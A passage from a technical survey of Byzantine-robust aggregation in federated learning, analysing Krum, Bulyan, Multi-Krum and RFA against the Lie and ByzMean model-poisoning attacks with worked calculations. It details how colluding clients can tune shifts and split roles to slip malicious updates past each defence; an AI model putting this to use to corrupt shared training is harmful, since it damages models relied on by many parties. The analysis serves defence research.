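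Other attacks exploit the fact that Krum adopts the selected update unchanged. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make the server adopt a model that only appears to resist manipulated inputs. Krum rejected the malicious updates when the attack retrained all the weights but accepted them when it retrained only the layer with the fewest weights. The attack failed against Bulyan and the trimmed mean because averaging altered the precise values it depended on.

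Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to test whole vectors, removing each selected vector before the next run, and then applies a trimmed mean to test each coordinate. *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes another defence, notes that the geometric median can replace Krum as the base rule.

The limit on Byzantine clients follows from these two steps. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version in which the server selects $n-2m-2$ updates and averages $n-4m-2$ values per coordinate. The last run of Krum then has $2m+3$ updates to choose from, the fewest it can handle, and the server has at least one value to average only if $m \le (n-3)/4$. With 51 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this version averages a single value, while a slightly different version described by Baruch and colleagues averages three. At its limit, Bulyan therefore does little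 more than take a median of the updates that Krum selected.

According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, Bulyan cuts the attacker's leeway in each coordinate to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. That stops the attack on a single coordinate. But an attacker can use this leeway in all $d$ coordinates, as the Lie attack does, and the length of the total displacement then does not shrink as $d$ grows. Chang and colleagues put Bulyan's error on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the same as the typical distance of an honest update from the mean. A faster variant, multi-Bulyan, runs the same procedure on top of Multi-Krum. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) prove in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that it approaches the speed of plain averaging when almost all clients are honest.

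### The score of a Lie update

A simple model, not taken from any of these papers, illustrates how Krum scores the Lie update. Suppose that every honest update is at the same distance $D$ from the honest mean, and that the honest deviations are perpendicular to each other and to the attacker's shift. Independent noise in many dimensions comes close to this. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $2D^2$. The vector of standard deviations has length $D$, because its squared length is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. A Lie update is therefore at distance $zD$ from the mean and at a squared distance of $(1+z^2)D^2$ from each honest update. The Lie updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero.

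With $n = 50$ and $m = 10$, each score covers 38 neighbours. At $z = 0.3$, the nearest neighbours of a Lie update are its nine copies and 29 honest updates:

$$9 \times 0 + 29 \times 1.09\,D^2 \approx 31.6\,D^2$$

The nearest neighbours of an honest update are the ten Lie updates and 28 honest ones:

$$10 \times 1.09\,D^2 + 28 \times 2\,D^2 = 66.9\,D^2$$

Krum selects the Lie update by a wide margin. It would select an honest update only if that update were within about a fifth of the typical distance from the mean, which is very unlikely when the noise spreads over many dimensions.

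The copies help the attacker but aren't necessary. If a single client sends the Lie update and the server still allows for ten attackers, the Lie update scores $38 \times 1.09\,D^2 \approx 41.4\,D^2$ and an honest one about $75.1\,D^2$. Krum selects a single Lie update whenever $z$ is below 1. Baruch and colleagues also say, without giving this calculation, that only one client needs to report the false parameters and that the attacker needs a few others only to estimate the mean and spread. The estimate can be poor. Averaging $c$ honest updates gives a point whose squared distance from the true mean is about $D^2/c$, so Krum still selects the false update if $z^2 + 1/c < 1$. At $z = 0.3$, averaging two updates is enough to meet this condition.

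With more copies, a larger shift can win. Once $z$ exceeds 1, the neighbours of an honest update are all honest and its score is $2(n-m-2)D^2$. The Lie update scores $(n-2m-1)(1+z^2)D^2$, so it wins if

$$1 + z^2 < \frac{2(n-m-2)}{n-2m-1}$$

The table compares this limit for 50 clients with the shift from the Lie formula that divides by $n-m$.

| Byzantine clients | $z$ from the Lie formula | Largest $z$ that wins under Krum (model) |
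|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 2.29 |

An attacker who knows that the server runs Krum can thus send a shift several times larger than the formula allows.

Multi-Krum reduces the shift from Krum's full $0.3\sigma$ but does not remove it. If the server averages the 40 best of 50 updates, the average includes all ten Lie updates and 30 honest ones, so it moves by $0.3\sigma \times 10/40 = 0.075\sigma$. This is more than the $0.06\sigma$ shift in a plain average of all 50 updates, because Multi-Krum discards ten honest updates.

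The model predicts that Bulyan would do as badly as Krum. The 30 updates Bulyan selects would include all ten Lie updates, the median would equal the Lie value in most coordinates, and the ten values nearest the median would all be Lie values. But when Xu and colleagues tested the same $n$, $m$ and $z$ on CIFAR-10, Bulyan kept more accuracy than Multi-Krum or plain averaging. The model does not explain this result, so its prediction is less reliable for Bulyan than for Krum.

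### A case the model gets wrong

The model is also consistent with the experiments of Baruch and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under Krum fell heavily with 20% of the clients Byzantine, where $z = 1$ is well inside the limit. With 5% Byzantine, or two or three of the 51 clients, the relative loss was 33%, half that at 20%. The model puts the limit on $z$ at about 1.02 to 1.04 in this case, so at $z = 1$ the Lie update's Krum score would be only slightly better than the honest updates' scores. Small differences between honest updates could then lead Krum to select an honest one in many rounds, which is consistent with the smaller loss.

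The MNIST experiment does not match this analysis. With $n = 51$, $m = 12$ and $z = 1.5$, the Lie update scores $26 \times 3.25\,D^2 = 84.5\,D^2$ and an honest update scores $37 \times 2\,D^2 = 74\,D^2$, so Krum should choose an honest client. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious parameters, but they do not report in how many rounds.

A failure of the assumption about perpendicular deviations is a more likely explanation than unequal distances from the mean, which would favour the honest side because Krum could pick an honest update unusually close to the mean. If honest updates vary a lot along the direction of the attacker's shift, some of them lie on the attacker's side, and the Lie update's score counts only the 26 of 39 honest updates nearest to it. If that variation is normally distributed, Krum would start to select the Lie update once the direction held roughly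 an eighth of the total variance. This is a large share for one direction among 80,000, but gradient noise in neural networks is far from evenly spread across directions.

The server's settings could also explain the result. If the server had allowed for 24 attackers, Krum's maximum with 51 clients, each score would cover only 25 neighbours. The Lie update would then score $45.5\,D^2$, against $50\,D^2$ for an honest update, and Krum would select it. A more cautious setting makes this attack easier because the attacker's copies fill a larger share of the neighbourhood. Unsquared distances would have a similar effect, with scores of $46.9\,D$ and $52.3\,D$, but the formula in the paper squares them, as does the Multi-Krum code in a public benchmark, Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*. Without a record of the scores, there is no way to tell which explanation is right. This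 uncertainty applies to shifts near the limit. At $z = 0.3$, the margin is too wide for any of these effects to matter much.

### Closer to the mean than honest updates

Xu and colleagues state the geometric point as Proposition 1 of the SignGuard paper. Suppose the data are IID, the variance of the gradients has a bound and $z$ is small enough. Let $\tilde g$ be the true average gradient and $g_m$ the Lie update. Then there can be an honest update $g^{(i)}$ for which

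$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_m - \tilde g \rVert^2 < \mathbb{E}\lVert g^{(i)} - \tilde g \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(g_m, \tilde g) > \cos(g^{(i)}, \tilde g)$$

The cosine measures how similar two vectors are in direction and is 1 when they point the same way. For the distances, the published proof compares an upper bound for the Lie update, $(1+1/n)z^2\sigma^2$, with an upper bound for an honest one, $(1+1/n)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the whole gradient. A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller distance, so the comparison shows only that the inequality is possible.

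If the attacker knows the exact mean and spread, the squared distance of the Lie update from the mean is $z^2$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates. At least one honest update has a squared distance at or above that average, so for every $z$ below 1 the Lie update is closer to the mean than that honest update. In the equal-distance model, it is closer than all of them.

A Lie update can also be much closer in direction to the mean gradient than an honest update is. Suppose the noise is twice as long as the mean gradient, and positive and negative coordinates balance, so that the Lie shift is perpendicular to the mean. An honest update then has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the mean, compared with about 0.86 for a Lie update with $z = 0.3$. A server that discarded the updates least similar to the average would remove honest clients first.

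### What the guarantee leaves open

If the condition that Blanchard and colleagues impose holds for 50 clients with ten attackers, the gradient is at least 19.6 times as long as the noise. A Lie shift of $0.3D$ is then at most 1.5% of the gradient's length, so the server could adopt the false update every time with almost no harm. If the condition fails, the theorem gives no guarantee about the direction of the next step. In the conference version of the Lie paper, Baruch and colleagues say that the attack exploits this second case and needs a high enough variance between the clients' gradients.

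Later work improved the constants. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) considers the ratio of the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average to the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. For a slightly adapted Krum, it proves that this ratio is at most $6(n-m)/(n-2m)$, which is 8 in the running example. Bareilles and colleagues call the worst possible ratio the robustness coefficient and lower the bound for Krum to about 7.8. For Multi-Krum with $q = n-m$, their bound is about 4.4. These guarantees hold for gradients of any length, but they still allow an error in the final model that can grow in proportion to the coefficient and the honest variance.

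The lower bounds show that Krum can actually incur some of this error. Suppose that 24 clients send 1 for a single parameter and 26 send 0, and that ten of those sending 0 are Byzantine. The honest average is 24/40 = 0.6, but Krum outputs 0 because the zeros have more close neighbours. The squared error is 0.36 and the honest variance is 0.24, so the ratio is 1.5. No rule could identify the Byzantine clients from these updates alone. With non-IID data, honest clients can split into groups like these, and Krum then selects an update from one group.

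The Lie attack is far from reaching these bounds. In the equal-distance model, a Lie update at $z = 0.3$ has a ratio of 0.09, while any honest update has a ratio of 1. In a single round, Krum therefore estimates the honest mean better when it picks the Lie update. As with the median, the harm accumulates over many rounds. If the spread stays constant and the honest errors are independent, the accumulated error after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{T}\,D$ when Krum picks honest clients and $0.3\,T D$ when it picks the Lie update. The error from the Lie updates becomes larger after about 11 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds it is more than nine times as large.

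## RFA and the geometric median under a small shift

Krum uses one client's update and discards the rest, so a Lie update with the best score takes full effect. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) proposes RFA (Robust Federated Aggregation), which keeps every update but gives distant ones less weight. It replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. A single distant update can hardly move this point, but a group of identical updates near the honest mean can move it further than they would move the average.

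### Weiszfeld's algorithm

Let client $k$ send the vector $w_k$ and hold a share $\alpha_k$ of the training examples. The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises

$$g(z) = \sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

Because the distances are not squared, each client $k$ pulls on the result with strength $\alpha_k$, regardless of its distance. Squaring them would give the weighted average, where a client's pull grows with its distance. For a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

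No general formula gives this point directly, so RFA approaches it with a method that Weiszfeld published in 1937. Starting from an estimate $z$, each iteration gives every client a new weight and takes the weighted average:

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k \rVert)}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k \beta_k w_k}{\sum_k \beta_k}$$

The small constant $\nu$, which Pillutla and colleagues set to $10^{-6}$, prevents division by zero when the estimate lands on an update. They call this version the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm. They proved that after $t$ iterations, $g(z)$ exceeds its minimum by at most a term proportional to $1/t$ plus $\nu/2$. In practice, three to five iterations gave a good solution, and they allowed three in their experiments.

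The earlier example with one Byzantine client shows the reweighting. Five clients with equal amounts of data propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −8.8 to one parameter. The first estimate is zero, meaning no change to the model.

| Update | Weight in iteration 1 ($z$ = 0) | Weight in iteration 2 ($z$ = 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 8.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 4.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.17 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 2.41 |
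| −8.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| New estimate | 0.68 | 0.84 |

In the first iteration, each weight times its update is 1 or −1, so the new estimate is (4 − 1)/4.38 = 0.68. The false value has 20% of the weight in a plain average, but only 2.6% in the first iteration and 0.6% in the second. The plain average is −1.0, while the estimate after two iterations is close to the median of 0.9.

Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, RFA does not require the server to guess how many clients are Byzantine, because Weiszfeld's algorithm uses only the updates and the fraction of the data each client holds.

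### Why RFA needs only secure averages

Pillutla and colleagues chose this algorithm largely for privacy. An update can reveal something about the data that produced it, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In undated slides, also titled *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla illustrates the protocol with two clients. They agree on a random number, then one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each masked update looks random to the server. The masks cancel when the two updates are summed.

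A server that sees only sums cannot run Krum, which compares individual updates, or sort the values for a coordinate-wise median. Cryptography can handle such non-linear rules too, but for $n$ clients and $d$ parameters, the extra communication rises from the order of $n \log n$ to at least the order of $nd \log n$.

Weiszfeld's algorithm avoids this overhead because each iteration is a weighted average. The server broadcasts the current estimate, and each client computes its own distance and weight. The protocol then adds up the weighted updates and the weights, and the server divides the first total by the second. Clients train only once per round, but they send a full-sized vector in every iteration, so three iterations need about three times as much communication as plain averaging. Pillutla found that a single iteration makes training more robust than plain averaging. *Byzantine-Resilient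 Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes reducing the communication load on wireless networks by having all clients transmit at once, so that their radio signals add up in the air to the sum the server needs.

The protection weakens when an estimate comes close to one client's update, because that client then has most of the weight. In the example, the client that sent 0.8 has 46% of the weight in the second iteration. The journal version of the RFA paper therefore defines a privacy guarantee by the largest share of the weight that any client may have.

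Secure aggregation also creates a weakness that Pillutla and colleagues exclude from their threat model. Each client reports its own weight, and the server cannot check it. If the fifth client in the example claimed a weight of 100 instead of 0.11 in the second iteration, the new estimate would be about −7.3 instead of 0.84. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat in this way. As a possible remedy, they suggest secure enclaves, which are protected hardware that runs code the device's owner cannot alter. RFA's guarantee therefore covers clients that send any vector, provided they keep the same vector throughout the round and compute their weights correctly.

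A Lie attacker can meet both conditions, since it sends one fixed vector and its influence comes from that vector's position. Secure aggregation even helps the attacker, because a server that sees only totals cannot detect that ten clients sent identical updates. If the server receives the updates in the clear and runs Weiszfeld's algorithm itself, clients cannot misreport their distances.

### The bound and what it permits

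Let $\theta$ be the share of the total weight that belongs to corrupted clients in a round. Pillutla and colleagues rely on a classical result about the geometric median. For any point $z$ and any $\theta$ below one half, RFA's output $\hat z$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta} \max_{k \text{ honest}} \lVert w_k - z \rVert + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\theta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the sum of distances at $\hat z$ may exceed the minimum. The factor in front of the largest honest distance is 2.25 when corrupted clients hold 10% of the weight, 2.67 at 20%, 3.5 at 30% and 6 at 40%. Whatever these clients send, the geometric median stays within a fixed multiple of the honest spread. A plain average has no such limit.

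For the Lie attack, let $z$ be the honest mean and suppose that every honest update lies at distance $D$ from it. With 20% of the weight corrupted, the bound allows the output to lie up to $2.67D$ from the honest mean. A Lie update with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is only $0.3D$ away, so RFA could return it in every round without violating the bound. A lemma in the convergence proof of Pillutla and colleagues contains a smaller constant, $(1-\theta)/\sqrt{1-2\theta}$, which is 1.03 at 20% and 1.34 at 40%. The geometry of the median justifies using this constant in the bound as well, but the bound would still allow a far larger shift than the Lie attack's $0.3D$.

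The convergence theorem in the 2019 paper covers least-squares problems with IID data and an exact geometric median. The server samples clients at random, so some rounds contain a larger share of corrupted clients than the population does, and the theorem requires enough clients per round to keep $\theta$ below one half throughout training. In one example, with 25% of the clients corrupted and 3.3 million rounds, this takes about 700 clients per round. The journal version extends the theorem to non-IID data, but with an error that grows with the differences between clients and that more training does not remove.

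The attackers' share of the weight can also differ greatly from their share of the clients. In one of the datasets that Pillutla and colleagues used, the largest client has 70,600 training examples and the median client has 1,170. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) gives every client the same weight because Byzantine clients may lie about how much data they have. With equal weights, $\theta$ equals the fraction of attackers among the clients in the round.

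### Where the geometric median settles

The equal-distance model with perpendicular deviations, used above to analyze Krum, also estimates how far a small shift moves the geometric median. The estimate weights all clients equally and is an illustration rather than a published result.

Every update pulls the estimate towards itself with the same strength, and the median lies where the pulls cancel. Suppose the estimate has moved a distance $tD$ from the honest mean towards the Lie updates. Each honest update is then $\sqrt{1+t^2}\,D$ away, mostly off to the side. Only a fraction $t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ of its pull points back towards the honest mean, while the sideways parts largely cancel. The $m$ Byzantine clients all pull in the same direction with full strength. The two sides balance when

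$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+t^2}} = \frac{m}{n-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{1-2\theta}} \quad \text{with } \theta = \frac{m}{n}$$

With 20% of the clients Byzantine, $t$ is about 0.26. If the attacker's shift $z$ is larger than $t$, the median stops at $tD$, or $t$ standard deviations in each coordinate. If $z$ is smaller than $t$, the honest clients cannot pull the median away from the Lie updates, so the median equals the malicious vector.

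With 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, a shift of $0.3\sigma$ therefore moves the geometric median by $0.26\sigma$ but the plain average by only $0.06\sigma$. The table compares the limit $t$ with the shift given by the Lie formula when the denominator is $n - m$.

| Byzantine clients out of 50 | Limit $t$ for the geometric median | $z$ from the Lie formula | Shift above which the geometric median moves less than the average |
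|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 2.24 |

Baruch and colleagues derived their formula for a coordinate-wise median, but its shifts also work well for attacking the geometric median. With 5, 10 or 20 Byzantine clients, the geometric median equals the Lie update, and with 15 it falls just short. The gap is larger with very many clients. At an attacker fraction of 20%, the formula then gives 0.32, but the geometric median reaches only 0.26.

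The last column shows what the server gains and loses by using RFA. The average moves by $\theta z$, which grows without limit, while the geometric median moves at most $t$. These two distances are equal at $z = 1/\sqrt{1-2\theta}$. The geometric median is therefore far better than no defence against a client that sends values thousands of standard deviations away, but worse against a shift smaller than about one standard deviation.

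The number of colluders matters much more for RFA than for Krum. A single Lie client out of 50 can get the best Krum score and determine the whole update, but it can move the geometric median by only about $0.02D$. Benjamin and colleagues note more generally that colluding attackers can craft updates that rules of this kind select, so that training slowly goes wrong. In the model, the shift in RFA's output grows in proportion to the number of colluders when they are few, and faster than that as they approach half of the clients.

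Stopping after three iterations helps the server slightly, because each further iteration moves the estimate closer to the true geometric median and, in this case, closer to the attacker's updates. In the example with a shift of $0.3\sigma$, an algorithm that starts from the plain average at $0.06\sigma$ reaches $0.15\sigma$, $0.19\sigma$ and then $0.21\sigma$, which is still more than three times as far from the honest mean as the plain average.

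Unequal distances would also reduce the shift. Honest updates near the mean counteract it more, because more of their pull points backwards. If half of the honest updates were at $0.5D$ and the rest at about $1.32D$, keeping the average squared distance unchanged, the limit at 20% would fall from 0.26 to about 0.19. The result depends less on the assumption that deviations are perpendicular. With a single parameter, no deviations can be perpendicular, but the ordinary median of normally distributed values has a similar limit, between 0.25 and 0.32.

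### RFA's own experiments

Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on two tasks with naturally non-IID data. The first was classifying images of handwritten digits and letters from EMNIST into 62 classes. They treated each of 1,000 writers as a client and trained a linear model and a convolutional network. The second was predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with 628 roles as clients and an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence. A tenth of the clients took part in each round on EMNIST and a twentieth on Shakespeare. The researchers ran RFA with the learning rates they had tuned for plain averaging without corruption.

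They corrupted the clients in two ways. In data corruption, clients trained honestly on damaged data (photographic negatives for EMNIST and reversed text for Shakespeare) with the original labels. In what they call omniscient corruption, the clients chose their parameters so that the weighted average became the negative of what it would have been. The corruption levels they examined over the course of training included 0%, 1% and 25% of the total weight.

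Under data corruption, RFA clearly improved the best test accuracy over plain averaging only for the linear model. The LSTM did equally well with both. For the convolutional network, Pillutla and colleagues report similar accuracy in the main text, but in the supplement they judge plain averaging better and note that RFA did not converge within its communication budget. At 25% corruption, accuracy fluctuated less during training with RFA than with plain averaging.

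The difference was much larger under omniscient corruption. Plain averaging diverged in every setting except the LSTM at 1% corruption, where a corrupted client took part in only about 5% of the rounds. RFA converged with the default number of clients per round, but some of its EMNIST runs with 25% corruption diverged when only 10 or 50 clients took part in each round.

Random sampling probably explains these failures. If a quarter of equally weighted clients are corrupted, at least half of a random group of ten will be corrupted about 8% of the time, and the bound then does not apply. For a group of 50, this happens about once in 8,000 rounds. Training on EMNIST lasted up to 2,000 rounds, so an occasional failure with 50 clients is plausible, and unequal weights make it more likely.

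Even when nobody attacked, RFA's accuracy on EMNIST was 1.4 percentage points below that of plain averaging, according to Pillutla. The journal version attributes such losses to differences between clients, since the geometric median gives less weight to honest clients with unusual data. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when each client shared only part of the model and kept the rest to itself.

None of these experiments tests a small shift. Malicious clients with a quarter of the weight must send about −7 times the honest parameters to reverse the average, and a vector that far away has little effect on RFA's result. Pillutla and colleagues did not design RFA to resist the Lie attack or test it against that attack. Their results are good evidence that RFA withstands large, conspicuous corruption, which agrees with the balance calculation for large $z$.

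### RFA and "GeoMed"

Later comparisons often include GeoMed, which takes the geometric median of the clients' gradients. RFA instead takes the geometric median of the parameters that clients reach after local training, which is five passes through their data on EMNIST and one on Shakespeare. Pillutla and colleagues call the two approaches "irreconcilably different". They prefer parameters because local training makes more progress for the same amount of communication, and because assumptions about the distribution of parameters can be easier to interpret.

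RFA and the geometric median produce the same model when each client takes a single local step, because sending parameters instead of gradients then scales all distances between updates by the same factor. With more local steps, the results can differ.

Papers do not always follow this distinction when naming the rule. Benjamin and colleagues tested a rule they call RFA, with three Weiszfeld iterations, but their clients send gradients. A GeoMed result may also come from a server that weights all clients equally or runs more Weiszfeld iterations. The balance calculation applies to both gradients and parameters because $t$ depends only on the attacker fraction. However, the harm from a shift of $t$ standard deviations depends on how widely the honest updates spread under the training method.

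## ByzMean: two groups that set the average

The Lie attack moves a plain average by only $(m/n)z\sigma$, because averaging dilutes the false updates. Xu and colleagues proposed ByzMean, which removes this dilution, in the SignGuard paper. Some of the Byzantine clients send a vector the attacker chose, such as the Lie update. The others send whatever makes the average of all updates equal to that vector.

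### The construction

Let $U$ be the vector the attacker wants as the average, and let $S$ be the sum of the honest updates. A group of $m_1$ clients, called the target clients here, sends $U$ itself. The remaining $m_2 = m - m_1$ clients, the balancing clients, all send

$$b = \frac{(n-m_1)U - S}{m_2}$$

The sum of all $n$ updates is then

$$m_1U + m_2b + S = m_1U + (n-m_1)U - S + S = nU$$

so the average is exactly $U$. Suppose that three honest clients send 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter, and that an attacker with two clients wants an average of −1. One client sends −1 and the other sends 4 × (−1) − 2.7 = −6.7. The five values add up to −5, and their average is −1.

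With no target clients and one balancing client, the formula becomes $nU - S$, the attack that lets a single client control a plain average. ByzMean splits that client's large displacement among several clients, and the attacker's other clients can send something inconspicuous.

The idea has two forerunners. Baruch and colleagues suggested setting aside one client to attack the plain average. That client only has to ruin the average, whereas ByzMean's balancing clients move it to a precise point. Blanchard and colleagues used two Byzantine clients to defeat the simpler rule that Krum improves on, which amounts to ByzMean with one client in each group.

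### What the attacker has to know

To set the average to an arbitrary vector, the attacker needs to know $n$ and the honest sum $S$, and to coordinate its clients' roles before the round closes. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker that can do this, since it sees every honest gradient and its clients can collude.

The attack needs less if its target is the Lie vector. Suppose the attacker knows only its own clients' updates, with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ in some coordinate. The target clients send $\hat\mu - z\hat\sigma$, and the balancing clients use $(n-m)\hat\mu$ as their guess for $S$. Substituting these values gives an average of

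$$\frac{m\hat\mu + S}{n} - z\hat\sigma$$

The first term is the average the server would have received if every client had been honest. The attacker therefore shifts the true average by the full $z\hat\sigma$ without seeing any honest updates, and errors in $\hat\mu$ do not weaken the shift. The attack does not require IID data, but if the data are not IID, $\hat\sigma$ measures only the spread among the attacker's own clients. The shift is proportional to the attacker's estimate of $n$, so overestimating the number of clients by 10% shifts the average 10% too far.

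If the server samples clients, $n$ and $m$ count only those in the current round, so the attacker has to know how many of its own clients the server picked. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, the attacker also needs to know those weights. However, its balancing clients can then claim to hold more data, which lets them send less extreme updates.

### How far out the balancing updates lie

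With the Lie vector as the target and an accurate estimate of the honest mean, $U = \mu - z\sigma$ and $S = (n-m)\mu$ in each coordinate. The balancing clients then send

$$b = \frac{(n-m_1)(\mu - z\sigma) - (n-m)\mu}{m_2} = \mu - \frac{n-m_1}{m_2}\,z\sigma$$

because $(n-m_1)-(n-m) = m_2$. Xu and colleagues give half of the Byzantine clients, rounded down, the role of target clients and set $z$ to 0.3. With ten Byzantine clients out of 50, each group has five members and the balancing updates lie 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 standard deviations from the honest mean. The table gives this distance for other fractions, both at $z = 0.3$ and at the $z$ from the Lie formula that divides by $n-m$.

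| Byzantine clients out of 50 | Target and balancing clients | Distance of balancing updates at $z$ = 0.3 | $z$ from the Lie formula | Distance at that $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 4.8σ | 0.08 | 1.3σ |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 2.7σ | 0.25 | 2.3σ |
| 15 | 7 and 8 | 1.6σ | 0.48 | 2.6σ |
| 20 | 10 and 10 | 1.2σ | 0.84 | 3.4σ |

At a fixed $z$, more attackers make the balancing updates easier to hide. With ten attackers, the balancing value is at $2.7\sigma$, and if honest values are normally distributed, about 87% of coordinates have no honest value that far out. With 20 attackers, the balancing value is at $1.2\sigma$, and three or four of the 30 honest values typically lie beyond it, so it is no longer an outlier. An attacker who raises $z$ as the Lie formula allows loses this advantage, because the target then moves away from the mean faster than the multiplier shrinks.

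### What each rule does with the two groups

The next table uses the models from the earlier sections to estimate how far each rule's output moves from the honest mean. It assumes 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and normally distributed honest values. The last column shows a Lie attack on its own with a shift of $1.5\sigma$, which moves the plain average exactly as far as ByzMean does. These are illustrative calculations, not published results.

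| Rule | Lie, $z$ = 0.3 | ByzMean, $z$ = 0.3 | Lie, $z$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.06σ | 0.30σ | 0.30σ |
| Trimmed mean, ten values cut at each end | 0.10σ | 0.20σ | 0.38σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | about 0.2σ | about 0.2σ | about 0.3σ |
| Geometric median | 0.26σ | 0.26σ | 0.26σ |
| Krum | 0.30σ | 0.30σ | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, 40 updates kept | 0.08σ | 0.04σ | 0 |

When the server takes a plain average, ByzMean moves that average by $z\sigma$ regardless of the fraction of attackers. This is $n/m$ times as far as the Lie attack moves it. The result is the same as if every client had shifted its gradient by $z\sigma$, as in the first experiment of Baruch and colleagues.

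**Trimmed mean.** A server that expects ten attackers removes the ten lowest and ten highest values in each coordinate. Against the Lie attack, it usually removes equal numbers of honest values from both ends, and the ten Lie values lower the remaining average by $0.10\sigma$. Under ByzMean, the five balancing values account for half of the removals at the lower end. The server therefore removes only five low honest values but ten high ones, and this imbalance shifts the average more than the five remaining Lie values do. The variant that keeps the values nearest the median discards the balancing values without removing high honest ones to match, and the shift falls slightly, from about $0.27\sigma$ under the Lie attack to $0.24\sigma$.

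**Median and geometric median.** A median depends on which side of it each value lies, not on how far away. Moving five of the ten false values from $0.3\sigma$ to $2.7\sigma$ leaves the coordinate-wise median unchanged in more than 90% of coordinates. The geometric median is just as insensitive in the equal-distance model, because every client pulls with the same strength and both groups lie in the same direction.

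RFA could still be vulnerable through its starting point. If the server starts Weiszfeld's algorithm from the plain average and the attacker has set that average exactly, the starting point coincides with the target updates. Each of them then gets a weight proportional to $1/\nu$, which is a million with the setting of Pillutla and colleagues. With five target clients out of 50, three iterations would move the estimate by less than 0.001, so RFA would return almost exactly $U$, however extreme $U$ was. RFA's error bound allows this because it contains a term for iterations that stop short of the minimum. Starting from zero prevents this unless the attacker's target is zero. An attacker with only a rough estimate of $S$ also could not make the average match $U$ precisely enough.

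**Krum and Multi-Krum.** Krum selects a single update, so one Lie update is enough for it to adopt the same vector under both attacks. Multi-Krum should drop the balancing updates, which are far from every update except their own copies. It would then average five Lie updates and 35 honest ones, so the shift would be half of what ten Lie updates would cause. For Bulyan, the same reasoning predicts a shift of roughly $0.2\sigma$ instead of $0.3\sigma$, but the model's predictions for Bulyan have already proved poor.

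The prediction for Multi-Krum reverses when there are many attackers. With 20 Byzantine clients and $z = 0.3$, each balancing update has nine identical copies and is close to ten target updates, so its Krum score is about $30D^2$, against $47D^2$ for an honest update. Multi-Krum would then keep all 20 false updates and only ten honest ones, and its output would move by $0.5\sigma$, compared with $0.2\sigma$ under the Lie attack.

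The attack's effect also depends on the version of Multi-Krum. If the server repeatedly runs Krum and removes the selected update, each score uses fewer and fewer neighbours. With ten attackers, after 33 selections, a balancing client's neighbours are almost all copies of its own update, and Krum starts to select these copies. A server that continued until no neighbours were left would select four of the five balancing updates, and its average would move by about $0.32\sigma$. Blanchard and colleagues' condition, $2m+2 < n-q$, prevents this by limiting the server to 27 selections.

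### Is the hybrid stronger than every single attack?

Xu and colleagues argue that ByzMean can incorporate any existing attack as its target vector, and that this makes it "even stronger than all single attacks". ByzMean can use any such vector, but it does not follow that it is stronger than every single attack. Half of the clients that would have sent the vector in the original attack have to balance the average instead. If a rule discards their balancing updates, those clients add nothing to the attack.

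The claim does not hold automatically, because ByzMean does not include the single attacks as special cases that an attacker could choose when they do more harm. Making every Byzantine client a target client would leave $m_2 = 0$, and the formula divides by $m_2$. The calculations predict that ByzMean does clearly more harm than a single attack against the plain average and the ordinary trimmed mean, almost the same against the medians and Krum, and less against Multi-Krum when ten of 50 clients attack. The SignGuard paper's results also contain exceptions. For example, the Lie attack did more harm than ByzMean to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, though ByzMean did more on the other three datasets.

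Comparing the two attacks at the same $z$ also favours ByzMean, because its balancing clients shift much further than $z$. A Lie attacker who sends $1.5\sigma$ from all ten clients moves the plain average as far as ByzMean does and the trimmed mean almost twice as far, but Krum and Multi-Krum should reject all ten updates. The advantage of ByzMean is therefore that it sets the plain average while still sending some updates that distance-based rules accept.

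The attacker can also split the clients unequally. With nine target clients and one balancing client, the balancing update would lie $12.3\sigma$ out and would still set the plain average exactly. Multi-Krum would move by $0.07\sigma$, almost as far as under the Lie attack. The trimmed mean would move by only about $0.11\sigma$, so an attacker who expects a trimmed mean needs more balancing clients than one who expects Multi-Krum.

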